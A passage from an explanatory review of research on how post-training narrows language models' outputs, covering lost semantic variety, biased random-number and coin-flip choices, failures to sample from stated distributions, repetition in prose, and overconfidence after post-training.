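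Sampling settings don't explain the main result. Lowering the base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its semantic variety by only 11% on average. Overlap between the test questions and the training data is also unlikely to be the main cause, since nine tasks with almost no overlap showed the same general pattern.

The team also tested whether written reasoning makes a model's final answers more alike. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. The paper reports no recovery of variety on any task, but its detailed results are less clear. In the final model, the mean distance between summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For summaries of two sets of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17.

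Those summaries also got worse without reasoning. On one of the news sets, the rate at which the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the regained variety may come from poor summaries. The paper's conclusion holds on most other tasks, where removing the reasoning changed variety only a little.

### Different words, similar content

On WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, sixteen stories from the post-trained model, Think, were much closer in content than the base model's, but their wording varied much more. Their mean semantic distance was 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the base model. The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct stories, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

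Karouzos and colleagues describe the loss of variety in Olmo 3 as semantic and not lexical, which fits ten of their 15 tasks. Semantic variety was lower in both finished models on all 15 tasks. Lexical variety was higher on ten, including all the open-ended ones, but lower on one summarisation task, two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming problems.

The large lexical increase on stories may partly reflect base models' tendency to repeat themselves. The measure pools the n-grams from all 16 answers, so a base model that repeats a phrase within one story gets a low score even if its stories are unrelated to each other. The base model's lexical score on WritingPrompts rose to 0.36 at the recommended temperature, which is higher and would make such repetition less common. Poor writing could also inflate the semantic score, since stories that wander from the prompt tend to be far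 apart.

Embeddings also miss some differences in what answers claim. The team therefore used a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Its score is near 0 when answers imply each other, 1 when they are neutral and above 1 when contradictions predominate. On PRISM, which includes questions about contested topics, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's semantic distance on the same task fell by 78%, so its answers became similar in wording and subject but could still contradict each other. This could mean that Think still expresses different positions or that it is inconsistent.

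### Is the lost variety only lost error?

A base model makes more mistakes than a post-trained one, and there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones. If post-training removed only wrong answers, the remaining answers would be more alike, and the loss of variety would be a sign of success.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks where software can check the answers. They calculated the mean distance among all 16 answers, then among the correct ones alone, provided there were at least two. Under the "only errors" explanation, the correct answers should be as varied after post-training as before. The last column in this table divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers:

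| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
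| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Removing errors accounts for nearly all the loss of variety on HumanEval, roughly a third of it in maths and very little on IFEval. The available results for the final Think model are similar. Other causes account for 95% of its loss on IFEval, about 70% on the three maths tasks and 65% on MBPP.

The paper's text reports lower shares for IFEval (83%), maths (57–64%) and MBPP (38%). The MBPP figure would change the conclusion by making error removal the larger part of the loss, but the underlying distances imply the reverse. The two parts may be swapped in the text, since 38% is 100% minus 62%.

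Even with the corrected figure, the comparison is limited because a problem counts only if a model solves it at least twice. The base model's average therefore tends to cover easier problems than the post-trained model's. This matters most for HumanEval, where the base model solved only 14% of problems within 16 attempts. However, a measure based on code structure is consistent with the embedding results. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it hardly changed for Instruct and fell only slightly for Think.

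Variety among correct answers is useful for majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many solutions and taking the most frequent result. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93% to 93.4%. Think had much less room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between models of equal accuracy. On algebra, the Think model without reasoning and an RL-Zero model both solved about 49% of problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think.

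Stories and questions about values have no answer key, so the same split isn't possible. GPT-4.1 mini picked the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so some of the lost variety must have come from bad stories. How much is unclear without a way to compare only the good ones.

### How early the choices narrow

The branching factor can show where in a reply a model has fewer plausible next tokens. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on knowledge questions, news and story writing, a task with forbidden words, and continuations of random strings. Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. The reduction could be much larger in the first few tokens, from about 12 to 1.2.

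The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, even in base models. To find out why, the team replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a reply with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then usually declined again. A model's own text thus seems to make its next tokens more predictable, with or without post-training. Post-training changes where the branching factor starts and how quickly it falls.

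Yang's team suggest that post-training mostly teaches a model to choose opening words that already lead to predictable continuations in the base model, and doesn't need to create a new way of writing. Base models are trained on many kinds of text, and once a reply starts with "Sure", for example, the rest is likely to be a helpful answer in a familiar format.

They tested the idea with a method called nudging. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model wrote most of each answer. Whenever the probability of its most likely next token was low, the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model supplied one word, and the base model continued from there. Most of these interventions came near the beginning of the answer, and the branching factor then fell quickly. It fell more slowly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

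This is evidence that a few words can make a base model's text much more predictable, but it doesn't show that the opening explains everything post-training does. The small model intervened wherever the base model was unsure, so it resolved difficult choices as well as adding stock phrases. Supplying words from a small base model at the same points would help separate the effect of an assistant's style from the effect of outside help.

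The team also measured how separate training stages affected story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another family of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF then reduced it to about 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest answers kept some of the variety that ordinary DPO lost.

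These results and the Olmo 3 results use different measures, but in both, SFT often causes the largest fall. Its share of the total fall varies with the data, the model size and the starting point.

### Why a higher temperature may not help

Raising the temperature may do little to recover variety if post-training has left few plausible alternatives. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and maths questions by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removing the top-p cut-off of 0.9. The accuracy of the large post-trained Llama 3 fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%, while its base version fell from 78% to 63.5%. The smaller models were more sensitive. The post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 63% to 50.5%, so post-training doesn't make every model robust to its sampling settings.

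When raising the temperature does have an effect, it can add bad text before it adds useful alternatives. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of variety that excludes invalid answers. It divides the effective number of valid answers by the total number of valid answers.

Researchers tested how models rank valid and invalid options by trying many possible next tokens in partly written replies. The model completed each version, and another language model judged whether the result made sense. A few valid tokens had most of the probability, while many others were far down the list, mixed with tokens that led to nonsense. A higher temperature moves probability from the top tokens to both valid and invalid tokens further down. A cut-off such as top-p either removes many valid tokens or keeps many invalid ones.

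The losses multiply over a reply. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) remain reachable at the end. The problem appeared across 14 models, and larger models ranked the options only slightly better. Bad options in the tail needn't come from post-training, since a base model can also give some probability to nonsense. But post-training can make the problem harder to correct by moving even more probability onto the few most likely options.

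### Models that vary too much

Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat every valid answer as equally desirable, so they always count more even coverage as better. A model meant to imitate people should instead match how often people give each answer. If 80% of people give one answer to a survey question and 20% give another, a model that splits its answers evenly is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues use human answers as the baseline, and find that some post-trained models give more varied answers than people do and others give less varied ones. The match ratio, described in the previous section, is the probability that two of a model's answers agree divided by the probability that two people's answers agree. In the example, people split 80/20, so two people agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a model splits its answers 60/40, two of its answers agree with a probability of 0.52,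 and the ratio is 0.76. The model's answers are more varied than people's, but it is a less accurate simulation because it gives the most common human answer less often than people do.

The same model can be too varied on one task and too uniform on another. Before the team fine-tuned them, the two Qwen models wrote more varied solutions to programming problems than people did, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. But the larger Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, was too repetitive on all three opinion surveys, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.02.

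The programming result has a similar problem with errors, because the human programs had all passed the website's tests while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore come from programs that don't work. For one of the four models, only 986 of the 2,647 problems had enough parseable programs to compare, so its starting ratio covers only those problems.

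A model can vary its answers about as much as people do and still give a different mix of answers. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10 on the surveys, close to the human level. But the median total variation distance between the model's answers and people's was at least 0.32 for every combination of model and survey. This means that for a typical question, at least about a third of the probability would have to move to different answers to match the human distribution. A small amount of fine-tuning made the smaller Qwen model too repetitive, with a ratio of up to 2.22 on one survey. Fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples brought it within 10% of the human level.

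## Random choices and the avoidance of repetition

Researchers need human answers for comparison to judge whether a model's stories or survey answers vary enough. Random choices are easier to judge because probability theory gives the expected proportions. A fair coin lands on heads half the time, and a fair draw from eleven numbers produces each number 1/11 of the time. If a model's answers differ from those proportions by more than chance would explain, the model or its sampling software is biased.

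Post-trained models tend to put too few repeats in lists of random numbers, but to give the same number far too often when users repeatedly ask for a single one.

### Three kinds of repetition

The word "repetition" has three meanings in this field. It can mean that an item recurs within a sequence, such as two 7s in a list of random numbers. Repetition aversion is the tendency to produce fewer of these repeats than independent draws would. It can also mean that wording recurs within one text, as when a model overuses a phrase or writes the same sentence again and again until it reaches its output limit. Finally, it can mean that separate runs of the same prompt give the same answer, which is an extreme form of diversity collapse.

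A model can repeat itself very little within a response but a lot across responses. Suppose it responds to every request for ten random numbers with 7, 3, 9, 1, 5, 10, 2, 8, 4, 6. No number appears twice in the list, but the list is the same in every run.

### Lists of numbers from 0 to 10

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Llama-Instruct, Meta's assistant. The other three came from the Tülu 3 project: one trained with SFT, one with DPO and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

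They first asked each model for a single random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, although 7 was already the most common. Post-training strengthened that preference, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The researchers measured unevenness with the χ² statistic, which is based on the squared gaps between observed and expected counts. By this measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models.

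For the 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers raised the temperature of each post-trained version until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The post-trained versions' numbers were still less evenly distributed, apparently because much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When asked for ten numbers at once, both base models most often produced lists with three repeats, as did an ordinary random number generator. All eight post-trained models most often produced lists with no repeats. Among the post-trained models, the SFT versions came closest to fair sampling, but they still avoided repeats.

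The fair baseline is easy to work out if we count repeats as ten minus the number of different values in the list. Any particular number is absent from a single draw with probability 10/11, and from all ten draws with probability (10/11)¹⁰, or about 0.386. The expected number of different values is therefore 11 × (1 − 0.386), or 6.76, which leaves an average of 3.24 repeats. For a list to have no repeats, the second draw must avoid one number, the third must avoid two, and so on:

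(11 × 10 × 9 × … × 2) / 11¹⁰ ≈ 0.0015

The full distribution for ten fair draws is:

| Repeats in the list | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 19.2% |
| 3 | 37.7% |
| 4 | 29.3% |
| 5 or more | 10.2% |

A list without repeats is already unusual, and two in a row would occur by chance about twice in a million attempts. A few lists are therefore enough to reject fair sampling, but detecting a mild preference for 7 can take hundreds of single draws.

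Showing that the numbers weren't sampled fairly doesn't show what caused the pattern. People also avoid repeats when they try to be random, so a model could learn this from human examples or from raters who think a list with two 7s looks less random. A model might also treat a request for ten random numbers as a request for ten different ones. West and Potts worded the instructions slightly differently for the base models, which often need more context to perform a task, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

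Sampling software can produce the same pattern. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) lists repetition, presence and frequency penalties among the controls most commonly available to users. These penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, so they can reduce repeats in a list even if the model itself has no bias against repetition. Anyone testing a commercial service for that bias would need to know that the penalties were switched off.

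Avoiding repeats can make a model look more random on a test that only counts how often each number appears. A list of ten different numbers includes all but one of the eleven possibilities, so the overall counts come out nearly even. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the three Tülu versions had χ² values between 18 and 23 for their lists, compared with 29 for the base model, so they would rank as more random on this test. This didn't happen with the smaller models, where the base version scored 14 and the post-trained versions scored between 52 and 129. In Llama-Instruct and the two Tülu versions trained with DPO, the choice of number also depended strongly on its position in the list.

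### Coin flips

Coin flips are a useful second test because psychologists have studied for decades how people fake them. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six chat models to flip 20 coins at temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and analysed the answers in overlapping windows of eight flips.

In eight flips, the result can switch between heads and tails up to seven times, and a fair coin switches 3.5 times on average. People switch about 60% of the time, or 4.2 times. Most of the models averaged around five switches, even at the higher temperatures. Long runs of the same result were rare, and three heads in a row almost never occurred. GPT-3.5, however, sometimes produced runs of five or more.

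GPT-4 alternated between heads and tails almost deterministically. Given the result of one coin flip, it assigned heads a probability of 0.1% on the next flip if the first was heads and 99.6% if the first was tails.

Llama 3 had a more distinctive pattern, beginning 638 of 655 sequences (97.4%) with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin produces 6.25% of the time. The rate was 100% at temperatures up to 0.6 and still 82% at 1.5. Llama 3.1 uses the same tokenization but didn't show this pattern. The paper's main list of models gives a Llama 3 identifier for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which casts some doubt on that comparison. But the 8-billion-parameter versions also differ. The first two flips had zero entropy in Llama 3, while the first flip in Llama 3.1 was almost evenly split.

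This looks like a good fingerprint of one model version, but it isn't evidence of a particular kind of training. All six models had been post-trained, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 may differ in other ways. Van Koevering and Kleinberg acknowledge that they don't isolate the effects of instruction tuning, RLHF and training data.

They looked for the source of the habit in text of the kind used for pretraining. In samples from two web-based collections, Wikipedia and a statistics forum, about 2.1 million documents in total, they found only 17 coin-flip sequences of ten or more flips, 13 of them from the forum. Only three of the forum's 54 shorter sequences began with HTHH, about as many as chance would predict. So models are unlikely to have learned the pattern by copying many published coin flips. But the search covered a tiny fraction of a typical pretraining corpus, and it couldn't include the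 private examples that developers use in post-training.

The format of the answer also affects how often a model switches. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 switched 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters, which is more often than chance, but only 38% of the time when it wrote them as one string, which is less often than chance. A test for repetition aversion needs to keep the format fixed, or it may measure the effect of the format instead.

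### The same answer in every run

When people ask for one random number at a time, each in a new conversation, the model has no access to its earlier answers and so can't avoid repeating them. The variety of the answers depends entirely on how the model's probabilities are spread across the possible numbers.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. The model answered 42 in 78% of them. When asked for an integer from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. When the instructions ruled out 42, it never gave that number but answered 37 in 52% of calls, so the concentration wasn't specific to 42.

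Other models had different favourites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls. GPT-5.4 was much less predictable. Its most common answer, 73, made up 11% of its answers, and it gave 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from fair draws.

Counting a model's answers can't fully separate its own probabilities from the effects of sampling software. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) avoided this problem by calculating the probabilities directly. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model would then stop. Without that last step, the probability for "1" would include every answer that starts with 1, such as 17.

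Ansari compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions. When choosing a number from 1 to 30, every post-trained version was further from uniform than its base model. The total variation distance from uniform rose only from 0.145 to 0.260 in SmolLM2 1.7B, but from 0.135 to 0.966 in Gemma 3 4B. The post-trained Gemma model gave 17 a probability of almost exactly 1. Cutting off unlikely tokens with a top-p of 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the distance, so sampling software wasn't the main cause.

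The 15 pairs aren't fully independent confirmations, because eight are Qwen models. The prompts also differed, since the base models saw two example requests with answers, while the post-trained models used their chat format and began their reply with "Answer:". Both setups made the models give a number at the same point, but the examples could still have influenced the base models' choices.

The post-trained models avoided round numbers and the ends of the range more strongly than the base models did. They almost never chose the lowest or highest number, while the base models chose these 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as the average number in between. In the range from 1 to 100, the base models chose multiples of ten other than 100 about 92% as often as expected by chance, while the post-trained models almost never chose them.

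However, the post-trained models didn't converge on the same number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3 1.7B, 17 was the base model's most likely answer, but the post-trained version gave 15 with a probability of 99.3%.

This doesn't fit well with a simple explanation based on typicality bias. If post-training only raised the base probabilities to a higher power, as in the formula from the earlier section, each model's favourite number would become more dominant but wouldn't change. In Ansari's results, only three of the 15 pairs kept the same favourite. The different prompts may explain some of the changes, but one favourite shifted from 17 to 15, with 15 chosen 99% of the time, which suggests that post-training added a new preference. The Llama 3.1 models that West and Potts tested fit the simple explanation better, since 7 was the favourite both before and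 after post-training.

Models also favour some answers over others when the options aren't numbers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven commercial models 200 choices between equivalent options, such as symbols, directions or shapes in an image. They repeated each choice 50 times at temperature 1.0 and divided the entropy of the answers by the maximum possible, so a score of 1 means an even spread and 0 means the same answer every time. On English text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. But Kimi's score fell to 0.18 in Chinese, so a result in one language may not describe a model's behaviour in another. The study didn't include base versions for comparison, so these scores don't show how much of the concentration came from post-training.

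Predictability is a disadvantage in games where players try to guess each other's moves. West and Potts had their models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even against this program. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, and the gap for its post-trained versions ranged from 21 to 50 points.

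### Tracing the change through post-training

Jang and colleagues also tested whether models could follow a stated distribution, such as choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%. They used five targets: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. Each model answered 200 times per target. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target:

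| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A perfect sampler would score about 0.04, because 200 answers never match a target exactly. A model that always gave the most likely option would score 0.54. The post-trained Qwen model also averaged 0.54, and its five individual scores match this strategy too. The base models also sampled poorly, and each missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin. Post-training didn't make every result worse. It brought the Llama model closer to the 70/30 target, from 0.15 to 0.02.

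Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without RLHF, so the effect does not require training on human preferences. This fits the earlier finding that SFT can narrow a model's outputs without any reward.

OLMo 2 became worse at every stage of post-training:

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
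| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 |

SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, and reinforcement learning added 0.03. Each stage builds on the previous ones, so these figures show where the errors built up in this sequence, but not what each method would do on its own.

One weakness of the comparison with base models is that they saw three example questions with answers, while the post-trained models got only the question in their usual chat format. To address this, the researchers kept the prompt the same and varied the models' parameters. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the post-trained model's, multiplied the difference by a number α and added the result to the base model's parameters. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released post-trained model, and 1.25 moves the parameters a quarter further in the same direction.

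| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to post-trained | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance from the target grew with the size of the update, apart from a tiny dip at the start for OLMo 2. The prompt didn't change, so it can't explain the rise. But the prompt seems to account for part of the original gap in Qwen, whose released model scored 0.459 with the base-style prompt and 0.540 with its chat format.

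The result at 1.25 needs some caution, because pushing a model beyond its released parameters could simply damage it. However, damage could make the answers more scattered, and the average probability of the top answer instead rose, from 0.85 to 0.95 in Qwen.

The researchers also checked whether additional training of any kind would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model and continues pretraining on trillions of tokens, without instruction tuning. It scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. More training by itself is therefore unlikely to harm sampling, although the test covers only one model and a code-focused corpus.

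The tests don't show which part of the post-training data or objective causes the damage. Equal rewards alone would leave the base model's proportions unchanged at the ideal optimum, so the cause could be uneven rewards, the examples used in SFT or drift during training. Jang's team suggest, but didn't test, training on the distribution of a group of answers, because judging one answer at a time can't penalise a model for giving the same one every time.

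### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Models that fail at random choice may still be able to state the correct probabilities. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one answer per call, including some that told it about its bias or gave it examples of correct sampling. The average distance from the five targets stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. Two other prompts asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as a list of 20 answers or as a set of probabilities, and both reduced the distance to 0.03.

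This difference is less surprising given that the request stated the target probabilities. The model only had to copy the instruction to write "A: 70%, B: 30%", and ordinary software then made the random draws using those probabilities.

A harder test used 100 questions from US opinion surveys, without giving the answers in the prompt. The researchers asked GPT-4o to play 100 people who differed in age, income, political party and other characteristics, and combined the responses. They also asked it directly how the population would respond. The combined responses had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 for the direct description. Drawing the simulated people from those who had answered each question didn't help.

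In a smaller test, the model answered 50 times for each of 100 combinations of simulated person and question. For 57 of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. So the model contained some information about how opinions differ, but separate calls didn't reproduce those differences.

One of the failed prompts told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer. For the 70/30 target, a number below 0.7 meant A and a higher one meant B. GPT-4o followed the rule, but all of its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose A every time. When it had to choose evenly from 1 to 5, only 37.5% of its answers matched the random number it had just written.

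Raising the temperature can't realistically correct such a concentrated distribution. For the 70/30 target, the log-odds of A over B were 14.75, so the model gave A more than two million times the probability of B. Restoring the 70/30 ratio would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's limit is 2. Stating the target made the distribution more concentrated, as the log-odds were only 6.5 without it.

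The lists of 20 answers also weren't random samples, even though their overall proportions were almost perfect. For a fair coin, GPT-4o tended to alternate between heads and tails more often than chance would predict, and it used the same order in each of ten separate calls. For one of the uneven targets, it grouped equal values together, which produced too many repeats in a row. In both cases, the model seems to have constructed a list with the right totals instead of making 20 independent choices.

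The Llama 3.1 8B base model could already describe the target distributions fairly well, so post-training didn't create this ability. When the base model was asked for lists of 20, its distance from the target was at most 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the post-trained version. However, the base model sampled from the targets unreliably. The post-trained version was slightly better at describing them but even worse at sampling from them.

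### Repetition in prose

In ordinary writing, early language models had the opposite problem and often got stuck in loops, especially when the software always picked the most likely token. Research teams led by Ari Holtzman and Sean Welleck published studies of this problem in 2020. Looping began as a weakness of models trained only to predict text, so it isn't a sign of post-training.

Post-trained models can still loop. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 repeated itself in two of ten attempts at a long task in Chinese. Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples reduced the rate on this task from 20% to zero, while DPO with about the same number of preference pairs didn't help. These samples are very small, and a model that still looped 20% of the time would produce ten clean answers in a row about 11% of the time.

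Wording can also recur far apart in a text, where it is harder to notice than a loop. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) counted repeated wording in much the same way as repeats in a list of numbers. For each length m, the method takes every run of m consecutive characters in a text and subtracts the number of different runs from the total number of runs. For example, "banana" has five two-letter runs (ba, an, na, an and na), of which three are different, so it has two repeats.

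The study measured the growth of the longest repeated passage in 100 long texts from each of four GPT models and in Project Gutenberg books of similar length. The texts averaged about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 and 600,000 for GPT-5. The earlier models produced many long repeated passages that added little information. These had largely disappeared in GPT-5, where the longest repeated passage grew much as it did in the human books on average, although its growth varied less from one text to another.

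GPT-5 still differed from people on a more detailed measure, which estimates how quickly the number of distinguishable character sequences grows as the sequences get longer. This growth was faster in GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini than in the books, while the average for the books stayed about the same whatever their length. Tanaka-Ishii interprets this as a sign that human authors return to and recombine earlier material more than the models do. If so, the newer models reuse too little of their own wording over long distances, even though they no longer repeat long passages unusually often.

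This resembles the lack of repeats in lists of numbers, but the two may have different causes. The study includes no base models, and the GPT models differ in size, pretraining and the length of their texts, so the results distinguish some machine-written stories from human ones but don't show that post-training caused the difference.

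## Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model that keeps answering 42 when asked for a random number is predictable but not wrong. When a question has a correct answer, concentrating probability on one answer in the same way can make a model overconfident. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

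The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. An invented model with 100 answers might look like this:

| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
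|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 94% | 37 | 74% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20, or 13 percentage points. The result depends partly on where the groups begin and end. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. If this model had reported 65% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 65 of the 100 answers are correct, but nobody could use its confidence to find the mistakes.

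Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence scores assigned at random give an AUROC of about 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

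### Three kinds of confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to add up to 1.

Agreement across repeated samples can also measure confidence on open questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers at temperature 1 and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They take the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Finally, a model can state its confidence in words, for example by writing that it is 80% sure.

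Agreement across repeated attempts, next-token probability and stated confidence can differ widely for the same question. Suppose a model reasons its way to B in six of ten attempts and to C in the other four, so agreement is 60%. Once an attempt contains the words "so the answer must be", the next token is almost certain to be whichever letter the reasoning supports, and the model may then add that it is 95% sure.

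Papers also use the same names for different quantities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the probability of the digits in a written confidence score, not the probability of the answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense, which includes whether valid tokens rank above invalid ones.

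### Why next-token training rewards honest probabilities

The next-token loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. As with the SFT loss, its average equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's, so it is lowest when the two match.

A model might be unable to distinguish between questions for which A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Assigning those probabilities to the answers gives an average log loss of 1.3 bits. Assigning 98% to A and 1% to each of the others raises it to about 2.7 bits.

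A reward for the chosen answer has a different optimum. If the model earns 1 point for a correct answer, its average reward is Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that answer i is right and qᵢ is the probability that the model gives it. Sampling answers with probabilities pᵢ earns 0.46 on average, while always answering A earns 0.60. The best strategy is therefore to give A a probability of 100%, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this effect but may not prevent it. If the reference model gives each answer probability pᵢ and the penalty weight is 0.1, the optimal probability for A is 97.5%.

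DPO has a related problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that the loss on a preference pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, however wide it already is. If the same answer is preferred every time a pair appears in the data, greater confidence in that answer never increases the pair's loss.

It is less obvious why a loss on tokens should calibrate whole answers. Nakkiran's team argue that a miscalibrated base model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. If the model gave its most likely answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time, it could make all versions of that answer slightly less likely. The team prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

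Their further claim that pretraining finds these improvements is a conjecture. The claim requires the model to be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict that distribution for five Qwen2.5 base models on school maths problems. Calibration was better where the prediction was easier to learn.

### From GPT-4 to open models

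The best-known early demonstration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI grouped the answer options in a subset of MMLU by the probability GPT-4 gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", with accuracy close to confidence, but the match was much worse after post-training.

GPT-4's base and post-trained versions performed equally well on average on multiple-choice questions across the exams OpenAI tested, so the mismatch between confidence and accuracy didn't simply reflect worse exam performance. But the plots cover one model and one type of question, and OpenAI published too little about the training to show which part caused the mismatch.

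Nakkiran and colleagues later ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, regardless of their size or accuracy. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

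Reasoning before answering also disrupted calibration in base models, but it made them underconfident rather than overconfident. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right even when it had only a modest majority. Comparing a post-trained model that reasons with a base model that doesn't would therefore mix the effects of post-training and reasoning.

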